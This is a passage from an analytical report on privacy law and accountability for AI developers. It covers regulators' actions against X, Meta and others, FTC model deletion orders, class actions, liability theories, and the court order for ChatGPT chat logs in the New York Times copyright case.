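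The DPC delayed the training and improved its conditions, but Meta still used people's posts by default. An objection form is little help to someone who does not know that a friend has written about her.

X began using its European users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok on 7 May 2024, and in August Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to the Irish High Court. Kelly and O'Shea explain that Irish law lets the DPC ask for an order to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of personal data when people urgently need protection. No lead authority in the EU had taken such a step before. According to Euronews' *X suspends data processing for AI model after legal complaint* (2024), X called the order "unwarranted" and complained that the DPC was singling it out.

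Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had collected up to 1 August, and the judge adjourned the case, as Irish Legal News' *X to suspend use of EU users’ data for training AI chatbot* reported. X later made the halt permanent. noyb objected that the DPC had not addressed the core violations, according to Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch ‘illegal’ AI training plan*.

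noyb had a point, because the settlement left open whether X had broken the law by training on the posts. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into that question, as the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced. So the quick agreement protected people first and left the slower legal judgement for later, which seems a sensible order as long as the judgement does eventually come.

### Agents and other people's messages

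In November 2026 the DPC confronted X again, this time because X had trained models on material about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relied on reporting by POLITICO, reports that the DPC called this a serious concern and asked X to stop, and that X confirmed it had suspended the practice. The halt applies only for the time being, according to the headline of Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*. The suspension also does not change the models X has already trained.

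On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) disclosed that several other companies, which it did not name, had similar plans to train models on data extracted from private messages. They would obtain the data when users connected an agent or similar tool to their email or messaging accounts. The companies committed not to do so after "extensive engagement", according to the DPC's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). The DPC considers such training a breach of the GDPR and says it will take further action if necessary.

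Its position on health records and other sensitive data is less absolute. Companies may not train on them "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which leaves room to dispute what full compliance requires. Several companies have agreed not to use such data for training, and talks with others continue.

The people who write to an agent's user are the hardest to protect. Suppose Maria emails her friend Tom about her cancer treatment, and Tom has connected an agent to his inbox. Tom accepted the agent's terms and can switch off training in its settings. Maria has no account with the company and probably doesn't know the agent exists.

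The usual legal protections all work badly for Maria. Tom cannot consent on her behalf. The GDPR generally requires a company that obtains data indirectly to inform the person concerned, but to write to Maria, the company would have to pick her address out of Tom's mail, using more of her data. It might also argue that contacting every correspondent would take disproportionate effort, which is an exception under the GDPR. Maria has a right to object to uses based on legitimate interests, but she can't object to something she doesn't know about. The DPC's statement also reminds people that they can opt out of training, but this advice is useful to Tom rather than Maria.

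Legitimate interests are also harder to invoke for private messages than for the public posts that Meta used, because the balancing test depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. Maria wrote to one person, so she had less reason to expect strangers to read her words than someone who posts publicly. Changing her email provider would not help either, since Tom's choice of tools is what exposes her messages.

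That leaves a rule that binds the company whatever Tom chooses, like the "no-flow" limits Cohen favours. A promise never to train on private messages is one such rule, and it protects Maria without requiring her to do anything.

The pledge may not protect Maria completely. Tom could ask his agent how to reply to her about her chemotherapy, which would make his question part of an AI chat, and the big American developers train on chats by default. Whether a promise about "private communications" covers his question depends on the exact terms, which the DPC has not published. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* describes the pledge as concerning training in Europe, so it is unclear what happens if Maria lives in Dublin and Tom in Chicago. The agent also still reads her message, even if no developer trains a model on it. The DPC says it will keep examining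 the other risks that agents create.

### Ten developers in Britain

The British regulator, the ICO, also prefers to start with talks. In January 2026 it credited these talks with changes to generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and with stopping some uses of data until companies could meet their legal obligations. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) adds that an estimated 18 million people in the UK use AI and will benefit. That figure seems to count everyone who uses AI, and it is weak evidence of how much the changes at three companies helped them.

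In October the ICO announced a larger set of commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI had all changed how they handle personal data or promised to. The companies agreed to explain more clearly how they use this data in training and to give people better ways to exercise their rights (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). X and xAI were not included because the ICO was already investigating them.

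Two of the changes are public in some detail. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it uses their data at each stage of building a model. Apple said it would add details of its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents and its assessment of legitimate interests. Both are changes to documents, and Waldman's research gives good reason to ask whether anything else changed. But a description of a specific filter is useful because a regulator can check it.

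The ICO also accepts that the way developers now train their models creates technical problems under British data protection law and the principles of data protection by design, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. It is raising these limits of the law with the government. One unsolved problem is how to remove someone's details from a model already trained on them, since unlearning methods are hard to check.

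Developers could take this to mean that the law requires something impossible, and critics could take it to mean that the whole industry is breaking the law and the ICO has decided to tolerate it. The ICO expects technical safeguards to improve, and its approach is defensible if the alternative is to withdraw products that millions of people use. In the meantime, the burden falls on people who cannot get their data out of the models.

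The ICO published its expectations of all developers of generative AI alongside the ten companies' commitments. Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that these expectations broadly match the EDPB's position but differ in the documents they require and in their treatment of sensitive data. Other developers can therefore find out roughly what the ICO wants without private talks of their own.

### Bans and model deletion orders

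Under the GDPR, regulators can also order a temporary or permanent ban on a particular use of data. In urgent cases, an authority that is not leading the case can act for its own country for up to three months. Italy used temporary bans against ChatGPT and Replika, and in January 2025 it banned DeepSeek from using Italians' data.

A ban puts more pressure on a company than a fine it can appeal for years, because the company loses business every day until it complies. A ban also takes the product away from people who rely on it, so authorities have reason to keep the ban short. A ban on collecting data, like X's suspension, does not change models that have already been trained.

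In the United States, the FTC can order a company to destroy models built from data it obtained unlawfully. The FTC usually cannot fine a company the first time it deceives its customers, so several of these model deletion orders came without a fine.

| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | It misled users of its photo app about face recognition and used their photos to develop the technology | Photos from closed accounts, and face recognition models built with users' pictures | None |
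| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | They collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from them | $1.5 million |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Its shops' face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely thieves | The images, and models built from them | None, but a five-year ban on using such systems for surveillance |
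| Gravy Analytics (2025) | It sold sensitive location data without making sure that people had agreed | Historic location data and products developed from them | None |

If Everalbum had deleted only the photographs, it would have kept a face recognition product that it could sell to businesses. An order to destroy the model takes away what the company gained, and nobody has to work out how to remove one person's influence from the model. Everalbum also had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. A company that breaks an FTC order can face a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation, whereas breaking an informal promise may have no direct legal consequence.

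None of these cases involved a large language model. Everalbum's models came largely from one app's photographs, so the misconduct was closely tied to the product. A chatbot's developer, by contrast, may have trained it on billions of web pages and a relatively small number of unlawfully obtained messages. Destroying the whole model would waste much lawful work and take the chatbot away from its users. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, European authorities can order a developer to erase a model, but they must act proportionately, and the developer would have a strong argument that deletion goes too far.

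Deletion may also come too late, because developers use the output of one model to train others, and those later models could keep some of what the first one learned. The threat of deletion is most credible before a company has built much on the data. In X's case, regulators would naturally target the models trained on Grok Bot's material, if X could identify them.

### Quick promises and slow rulings

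The best argument for negotiated changes is that they can come before the harm is done. The companies in the DPC's December statement dropped their plans before training began. Google's location-data case took eight years to produce a fine, and a fine doesn't remove private messages from a model. A company that has agreed to a change also has nothing to appeal, so a court is unlikely to undo it the way the Rome court undid Italy's decision.

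Promises are much harder to check. Nobody outside a company can see whether private messages have entered its training data, and membership tests rarely detect a single document. The DPC can demand records, but the public does not know which companies made the promise, so it cannot compare the promise with what they do. An employee who saw her employer training on private messages could not tell whether it was breaking a commitment. Publishing the names and terms would largely solve this problem with few drawbacks, although some companies might then be less willing to agree. In Britain, the ICO named all ten developers that agreed to changes, which suggests that this risk is manageable.

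A private agreement also sets no precedent. The DPC has now stated publicly that training on private messages breaches the GDPR, which will guide other developers, but no court has tested that view. Companies also have reason to dislike this uncertainty. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its multimodal models in Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation, Euronews reported. Settling each case in private is unlikely to make regulation more predictable.

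X's record gives a rough test of whether agreements last. In 2024 it agreed to stop training on one set of posts, and two years later it was training on other people's data from its agent. This pattern fits a systemic failure, in which a company gives up one source of data but turns to another because it still needs training material. But two episodes at one company are weak evidence, and the data were different enough that even a court ruling in 2024 might not have prevented the second episode.

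Private talks between the company and the DPC also exclude Maria and groups like noyb that might speak for her. In Bovens's terms the company is still accountable, since the DPC can question it and impose consequences. But the DPC is accountable for its own work too, and outsiders cannot easily judge whether it settled for too little when they cannot see what it asked for.

Supervision probably depends on the possibility of court action and fines, since a company has less reason to take advice from an authority that never uses them. X called the court order unwarranted in 2024 but still gave an undertaking within days of the DPC's application. In 2026 a request was enough, but that doesn't show that authorities can do without these tougher measures.

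### Changing the law instead

Legislators can also change the law if common training practices fit it badly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and two of its changes to the GDPR deal directly with AI.

The first would state that developing and running AI systems can be a legitimate interest. A company would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, limit the data it uses, give people an unconditional right to object, and get consent wherever another law requires it. The second would cover sensitive data, such as health details, that end up in training material by accident. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could keep the data but would have to stop the model from revealing them.

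The case for the first change is that it mostly puts into law what European regulators already accept. The EDPB's Opinion allows companies to rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for training if they pass the usual tests, and Meta relied on that basis in 2025. A clear rule would reduce some of the uncertainty developers complain about, and it would come from a public legislative process instead of private talks. The second change responds to a real difficulty, because a developer that copies much of the web cannot avoid collecting information about some people's illnesses.

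Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, sees the proposals as a land grab. In a remark accompanying The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), he warns that everything people have entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations". This overstates what the text would allow, since the balancing test and the right to object would remain, but it is a more reasonable prediction of how companies might use the new wording. A law that names AI development as a legitimate interest would give companies a stronger starting position in every negotiation with a regulator, and their own lawyers would be the first to interpret the vague term "disproportionate effort".

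The amendments to the GDPR were still proposals in late September 2026, unlike the AI Omnibus, which had already postponed parts of the AI Act. The DPC's December statement therefore rests on existing law. The proposed right to object would be stronger than the current one, which lets a company refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons. But Maria would still have to find out about Tom's agent before she could object.

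## Can lawsuits and liability hold companies to account?

If Maria did learn that a company had trained a model on her emails to Tom, she could sue for damages instead of waiting for a regulator. But she might not know whom to sue. One company may have trained the model behind Tom's agent, another may have adapted it to read email, and Tom's employer may have installed it.

### Who answers when several companies are involved

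In a 1996 essay, Nissenbaum called this difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a computer system that causes harm, the person who acted last may have decided very little. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning makes the problem worse. Developers often build on models that other companies trained, each with many contributors of its own. Developers can also use statistical error as an excuse. If a skin cancer detector is right 94% of the time, its developer can describe any missed cancer as an expected error, even if careless work caused it.

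In Mühlhoff's depression example, researchers, a software company and an employer all contributed to the applicant's rejection. The employer may not know what the hiring tool infers from a voice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that companies in such a chain may keep known risks confidential or fail to notice them, and that some risks appear only when several companies' products work together. Companies also tend to see little of the chain beyond their direct contractual partners. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon", according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

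Data protection law deals with this by asking who decided why and how to use the data. A processor, which only follows a controller's instructions, has fewer duties, so companies have a reason to call themselves processors. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* says that a contract does not necessarily settle the matter, because the roles depend on who has real influence. Applied to the clinic and its AI supplier, its analysis would look roughly like this:

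| Use of data | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| The supplier collects web text and trains its model | The supplier, as controller |
| The supplier adapts the model for the clinic using patients' messages | The clinic, with the supplier as its processor, if the clinic has meaningful control; otherwise both, as joint controllers |
| The supplier runs the adapted model to draft replies | The same two possibilities |
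| The supplier trains its next model on the messages | The supplier, as a separate controller |

The ICO thinks joint controllership can close gaps in accountability. A clinic that rents a closed model cannot see what went into it or change how it works, so it may be unable to manage the risks even if the contract makes it the only controller. Joint controllers must agree on who does what. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a patient can claim her whole loss from any controller or processor that shares responsibility for it, without having to work out how much each one contributed. That company can then recover the others' shares.

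Developers objected to this. They accepted that they are controllers when they train a model, but most who responded to the ICO wanted to be processors, or at least not joint controllers, once a customer uses it. A trade body warned that the stronger company might push its duties onto the weaker one. In *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, the ICO kept its position and replied that joint controllers need not have equal responsibilities. It also rejected the argument that, because the customer benefits too, a developer is merely a processor when it uses the customer's data to improve its own model.

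Joint controllership would help the rejected applicant less. The employer and the software company may both be liable for scoring her interview, but she probably has no claim against the researchers, because they trained the model on patients' data, not hers.

Other EU rules fill only some of these gaps. The EDPB (2025), in webinar slides, advises a company that deploys someone else's model to check that the developer did not build it unlawfully, which will be hard if the developer publishes only a thin summary of its training data. The AI Act treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, and the revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective software and components liable without proof of fault, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. The Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But its recitals state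 that a privacy infringement does not by itself trigger this liability, so a patient could claim if defective software injured them, but not if it only exposed their messages.

### What a claimant has to prove

In US federal courts, a claimant must show a concrete injury before a judge will consider whether the company broke the law. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the case about false terrorist alerts. TransUnion had put the alerts on the credit files of 8,185 people and had sent 1,853 of those files to other businesses. The Court let only those 1,853 people sue over the alerts, although Congress had given consumers a right to damages.

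Citron and Solove (2022) object in *Privacy Harms* that such rulings let judges override Congress's view of what counts as harm. They also explain that privacy claims fare badly under this test because the consequences for each person are often small, such as frustration, and may depend on what someone does with the data years later. State courts can apply looser rules, which is one reason state privacy laws matter so much in American litigation.

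The EU Court of Justice took a different approach in *Österreichische Post* (case C-300/21), decided in 2023. Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings from social and demographic data, and concluded that one man probably favoured a particular party. The company had not shared this conclusion with anyone, but the man had never agreed to this use of his data. He claimed €1,000 because it had upset him and made him feel exposed.

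The Court held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, so the man had to prove that the breach had caused him damage. The damage could be non-material, such as distress, and national courts could not require a minimum level of seriousness. In an American federal court he would probably have lacked standing to sue, like the 6,332 people whose files TransUnion had not shared with anyone else.

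The European rule fits harms from inference much better. But few lawyers would take a €1,000 case on its own, and someone who wants damages for AI training may be unable to prove that the developer used her data. Since 2023, EU law has let approved organisations sue on behalf of many consumers at once, which spreads the cost.

### What recent suits have achieved

Many American privacy suits are class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Claims about faces and voices have an advantage because of Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting such data, and sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one.

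Google and YouTube agreed to pay $6,022,500 to settle claims that two video editing features scanned users' faces without consent (Mealey's, *$6 Million Settlement Approved In YouTube Biometric Privacy Class Action*, 2026). One feature blurred faces, and the companies argued that it was designed to protect privacy. Top Class Actions (2026) expected each claimant to receive about $900. At that rate, the fund would cover fewer than 7,000 people, even before legal fees.

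Future payments under BIPA may be smaller because Illinois amended the Act in August 2024 to count repeated scans of the same person by the same method as one violation. An employer that negligently scanned a worker's fingerprint without consent twice a day for 250 days would owe her $500,000 if every scan counted as a separate violation, but $1,000 under the amendment. On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, applied this limit to suits already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

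The most unusual settlement involved the face recognition company Clearview AI. Nearly every American could belong to the class, and Clearview could not pay them all. The class would instead receive a stake in the company's future value (The Record, *Clearview AI settles class-action privacy lawsuit worth an estimated $50 million*). In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit overturned the approval of this deal because it gave some members far more money than others, without separate representatives to bargain for the nationwide class and the state groups (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026, in *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*). Writing for the court, Judge Hamilton (2026) found no inherent problem with paying people in equity or with not ordering Clearview to change its conduct.

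If a new settlement keeps the equity stake, people whose faces Clearview copied will gain when the company grows. That may be the only way to get money out of a company with little cash, but it means the victims profit from the practice they sued over.

Consent still defeats some claims. A federal judge in California dismissed a suit alleging that Meta had secretly captured "voiceprints" from users of its messaging services, because the plaintiff had accepted Meta's use of his data when he opened his account (Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*). But an Illinois woman's voiceprint claim against Meta under BIPA survived because whether Meta's recordings could identify her was still in dispute (Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*).

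Some of the larger sums come from cases that have little to do with AI. Users of Flo, an app for tracking menstrual cycles, sued over the sharing of their health data. Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million to a class of about 12 million people (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Flo App’s $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod*, 2026). The total was $59.5 million by the time the judge said he would give final approval, or about $5 per class member before fees. He cut the lawyers' request for $19 million by 5%, telling them they were "taking money out of consumers' pockets" (Law360, *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*). In another case, about the sale of personal data in advertising auctions, Google's users got no money, while their lawyers asked for $128 million and received $21.8 million (Atkins, *Google Ad Privacy Deal OK'd, But $128M Fee Bid Cut To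 $22M*, 2026).

According to Duane Morris (2026), a law firm that tracks class actions, the five largest American privacy settlements in the first half of 2026 totaled $624 million. The top five in product liability and mass injury cases came to $8.6 billion, nearly 14 times as much.

Newer suits challenge how companies train and run AI products, but they have not produced results. Two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI let outside contractors read millions of conversations (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* describes suits accusing the transcription company Otter.ai of training on users' conversations, and a rival, Granola, of having its notetaking bot join video calls without the participants' knowledge. A suit over Meta's AI glasses now includes bystanders who say they never agreed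 to be filmed or to have the videos used for training (Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*). Meta cannot easily point to terms that the bystanders accepted, and Maria would be in the same position as them.

### Cofone's case for liability

Cofone wants to prevent results like the voiceprint dismissal. In his view, a company that drafts its privacy policy carefully and completes the required procedures can escape responsibility for the harm it causes. He would make companies liable for exploiting people through their data even if they had followed every procedure, and users could not waive this protection by clicking "agree".

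In *Harm and Power in the Information Economy*, Cofone (2024) compares this with driving. Traffic law prevents many accidents by requiring working lights and setting speed limits, but a driver who obeys these rules and still causes a crash through carelessness has to pay for the damage. Because legislators cannot foresee every dangerous situation on the road, a judge decides afterwards whether the driver was careful enough. In *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, Cofone applies the same reasoning to AI, where the harm often depends on what a company infers from data long after collecting them.

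Cofone's proposal would let the rejected applicant sue the company that sells the depression tool even if it had completed an impact assessment, appointed a data protection officer and published an accurate policy. A court would ask whether the company had exploited her for profit, considering who was involved, the kind of information, and how the company had obtained and used it (*Privacy Loss and Harm*, 2024). The proposal goes further than *Österreichische Post*, since a claimant under the GDPR must first prove that the company broke one of the regulation's rules.

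The comparison with driving has a weakness. People know when a car has hit them, but the applicant will probably never learn of the inference and so won't sue. Liability would work better for inferences if companies also had to tell people about them.

Cofone wants regulators to fine companies for practices that affect many people, while individuals sue for compensation for their own harm. A breach of data minimisation or privacy by design could also give people grounds to sue when regulators had not foreseen the harm.

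### Putting a price on privacy

At an online symposium on Cofone's book, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale asked how courts should value these harms. He has since discussed the insurer Aetna, which mailed about 12,000 people letters in envelopes with clear windows, revealing that they had been taking HIV drugs. Relatives may have seen some of the letters, while perhaps only a postal worker saw others. Aetna settled for $17 million. Each person was due $500, and those who had suffered more could receive up to $20,000, which Pasquale thinks may be too little for the worst cases.

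Cofone answers that courts already award damages for similar injuries. In continental Europe, they could treat exploitation as an injury to dignity, because the company has used a person merely as a means to make money. The European Court of Human Rights has awarded damages for non-material harm in roughly two-thirds of the cases where it found that a state had violated someone's privacy, and the average award was about €16,000. Common law courts could award damages as they do for emotional distress, based on how a reasonable person would have felt. In some jurisdictions, awards for emotional distress have reached $100,000. A regulator can fine a company without working out what each victim lost.

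These precedents work better for one claimant than for millions. At €16,000 each, the 12 million Flo users would be owed €192 billion. Even €100 each would total €1.2 billion, roughly twenty times the actual settlement. Judges and legislators are likely to resist sums like these, as Illinois did when it limited damages for repeated scans. Human rights judgments also concern what states did to particular people, and a court could reasonably decide that an app sharing data with an advertiser causes a smaller injury. Cofone's method gives judges a starting point, but they would still have to choose a much lower figure for mass claims, and he doesn't explain how.

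### Compensation afterwards, or rules in advance

Bietti (2024), in *Can Private Law Protect Privacy in Today's Economy*, doubts that compensation after the event should be the main remedy. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, so the people least able to use the law may get nothing. Compensation also doesn't stop the practice, so if Google has to compensate users for secretly tracking them, it may keep tracking everyone as long as it can afford to pay. Bietti would prefer firm limits set in advance, such as bans on behavioural advertising or on police use of face recognition, enforced by a well-funded expert regulator. She also worries that judges, who know little about what happens inside a technology company, would have to guess what "data minimisation" or "loyalty" requires of it.

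The Clearview deal supports Bietti's second point, because it did not require the company to change anything. But she accepts that liability might eventually deter companies from tracking people, and calls this the strongest reply to her criticism. That will depend on how much companies have to pay, and $5 per user seems unlikely to change a profitable business.

Cofone concedes much of this. He agrees that rules made in advance are essential in areas such as automated hiring, and he supports banning some high-risk practices and auditing face recognition before companies deploy it. He also wants people to be able to bring claims collectively. But he thinks rules made in advance will always miss some harms, because what counts as harmful varies with context and nobody can predict every inference. He admits that giving courts this power could have significant drawbacks in some countries. He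 and Bietti therefore disagree mostly about emphasis, and she supports wider liability as long as it does not replace regulation.

Kaminski agrees that privacy needs liability but defends data protection law. Cofone criticised the GDPR for relying on procedures and praised the AI Act for banning some practices outright. Kaminski replies that institutions matter at least as much as the wording of a law. The EU Court of Justice, which interprets the GDPR, treats data protection as a fundamental right and has often read the rules generously. In *Österreichische Post*, for example, it turned a brief clause about non-material damage into a right to compensation for fairly minor distress. The AI Act, by contrast, gives individuals no right to sue and leaves much of the detail to private standards bodies.

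Kaminski also argues that lawsuits are useful even without compensation, because they can force information into the open when regulators have become too friendly with the companies they supervise. Cofone adopts this point and agrees that it matters who interprets the law. He has also become less enthusiastic about the AI Act, writing in 2025 that its definition of high risk is too narrow.

Nikolas Guggenberger objects to the comparison with cars and other dangerous products. A faulty brake injures people in much the same way whatever they want from a car, but people want different things from privacy. One user may be glad that an app infers her mood from her music, while another finds it intrusive. Guggenberger therefore thinks a court would have to examine each person's preferences, which would make mass claims very difficult. But he shares Cofone's distrust of online consent. In *Privacy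 Beyond Consent* (2024), he contrasts the ideal of a contract negotiated between informed equals with the standard terms that people accept in practice.

Cofone agrees that data harms differ from product injuries because they come from unequal power, but he thinks this is a reason to shift responsibility onto companies. He also argues that courts could ask whether a reasonable person would have felt exploited, without studying anyone's preferences, just as they already judge carelessness by what a reasonable driver would do. This seems right for clear cases, such as selling the HIV data of a dating app's users. It is less convincing when companies infer people's moods, because reasonable people disagree about that and a judge would in effect be choosing between them.

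### Duties of loyalty

Some scholars would change the relationship between companies and users before any harm occurs. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School uses the term "information fiduciaries" for companies that collect personal information in exchange for a service. He argues that they resemble doctors and lawyers, who may use what they learn only in limited ways. *Information Fiduciaries* explains that the theory has become popular but has also attracted sceptics. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) proposes barring companies that process people's information from self-dealing, which means using their position to benefit themselves at users' expense.

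A chatbot company with this duty could not use a patient's confession about her drinking to sell her a loan, even if its terms allowed it. She would not have to show that anything bad had followed, as she would under Cofone's proposal. But the duty mainly governs what Viljoen calls vertical relations, those between a company and its users, and does little for other people. Tom's agent could serve Tom loyally while its developer learned about Maria's cancer, and a lender that owed loyalty to its customers might still buy data about everyone else.

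It could also conflict with directors' existing duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If targeted advertising earns most of a company's income, a board that put users first would probably lose its shareholders money, at least until the law made disloyalty to users more expensive.

### When shareholders sue the board

Shareholders can hold directors to account for privacy failures that cost the company money. Facebook shareholder Karen Sbriglio filed a derivative suit in April 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for 190 million over privacy failures*. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders of allowing repeated privacy violations, which led to a $5 billion fine from the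 FTC. They also alleged that the board had agreed to the fine partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M*, 2026). The defendants denied the allegations.

Claims that directors failed to supervise a company are very hard to win in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) describes the claim against Meta's directors as the first of its kind to reach trial. The trial began on 16 July 2025 and ended the next day, before Zuckerberg had to testify. The defendants agreed to pay Meta $190 million, and the court approved the deal in April 2026.

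The settlement paid Meta $190 million, about 2.4% of the $8 billion the shareholders had sought, and paid Facebook's users nothing. The directors' liability insurance covered the payment, and the shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of it (KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*).

The suit still put pressure on directors, who risked having to explain under oath what they had known. Some executives may fear that more than a payment their insurers will make. The board also agreed to change its rules on directors' conduct, insider trading and the protection of whistleblowers. But shareholders have little to sue over if a privacy violation makes money and goes unpunished. In this case, they could claim billions only because a regulator had already imposed a huge fine.

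### Protection for employees who report violations

Employees can reveal practices that users, shareholders and regulators cannot see, but they risk their careers by doing so. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees who report breaches of data protection law. Companies with at least 50 workers must set up a confidential way to report breaches, and they may not dismiss or demote someone for using it. An employee can also go straight to an authority such as the DPC. She is protected even if her report turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. If she goes to the press, she is generally protected only if earlier reports brought no adequate response or the public is in urgent danger.

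In the United States, protection for whistleblowers depends more on what they report. The Securities and Exchange Commission can reward people who expose violations of securities law with 10% to 30% of the money it collects in larger cases. An employee who found her company training on private emails would qualify only if the company had also misled investors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks, which would rarely include privacy violations.

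Even the European rules help less when a company's promises to the DPC stay private, because an engineer may not recognise when the company breaks those promises. If nobody reports the breach, Maria may never learn that she has a claim.

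## How do design, opacity and accountability affect one another?

A company that trains a model on a user's emails has little reason to stop if the user will probably never find out. Opacity thus weakens accountability, and weak accountability removes a motive for protective design. Improving one of the three can also make another worse. A lawsuit can expose private chats, an explanation can leak training data, and a product that protects its users well can be hard to inspect.

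### What secrecy is worth to a company

Suppose a chatbot company could earn €50 million by training on messages it had promised to delete, and the fine for doing so would be €200 million. A company that cares only about money will compare its gain with the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

| Chance of being caught | Share of fines that survive appeal | Expected fine | Does it deter the company? |
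|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | €20 million | No |
| 30% | All | €60 million | Yes |
| 30% | 40% | €24 million | No |

In the last row, the fine would have to rise to about €417 million to deter the company again. Delay also weakens deterrence. If the company pays eight years later and can earn 8% a year on the money in the meantime, a €200 million fine costs it the equivalent of €108 million today. With a 30% chance of being caught, the expected cost falls to about €32 million, even if courts uphold every fine.

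In the same example, the company would pay almost €30 million to keep regulators from finding out which messages it used. At a 30% risk, with every fine upheld, it would drop the practice and earn nothing from it. If it could cut the risk to 10% by keeping no record of those messages, it would go ahead and expect to make €30 million.

The GDPR limits this strategy, because missing records can themselves breach the duty to demonstrate compliance. But a regulator has to suspect a problem before it asks for the records, and some uses of data are hidden from the people they affect. Users could see Meta's Android app making suggestions from their photos, but a job applicant cannot see that a hiring tool has marked her as depressed.

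The sums leave out several things that can deter a company when fines do not. Bad publicity was enough to make OpenAI withdraw its searchable chats. A regulator can order a company to stop offering a product, which may cost it more than the fine. Many employees want to protect privacy, and some will refuse to build a feature or will report it. Opacity weakens publicity and product orders too, because they depend on somebody finding out, but employees may already know.

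### A copyright case that needed other people's chats

Holding a company to account can intrude on people's privacy. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of articles to build ChatGPT. Other news publishers brought similar suits, and a federal court in New York is handling them together. One of the main questions is how often ChatGPT repeats the publishers' articles. The evidence is in the conversations of users, who have nothing to do with the dispute.

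OpenAI used to delete some of those conversations, including ones that users had asked it to delete. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), who supervises the evidence in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered the company to keep everything it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September.

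By then the two sides were arguing over how many chats OpenAI should hand over. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The publishers say they asked for 120 million. As a first step, they accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI offered instead to search the sample and produce only the chats that involved the publishers' work (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. OpenAI appealed, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that disclosure on this scale was incompatible with the rule that demands for evidence must be proportionate. In January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

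OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but Wang concluded that the publishers needed chats that seemed irrelevant as well as relevant ones. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how common copying is, because calculating a rate requires counting the chats without copying too. A search that OpenAI designed and ran would also have required the publishers to trust their opponent.

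Wang thought that removing identifying details and restricting the lawyers' use of the chats by court order protected users well enough. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* disputes this because chats without names can still reveal who wrote them. The objection is sound, but the risk is much smaller than if the chats had been published. OpenAI says its access controls are designed to stop the publishers from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

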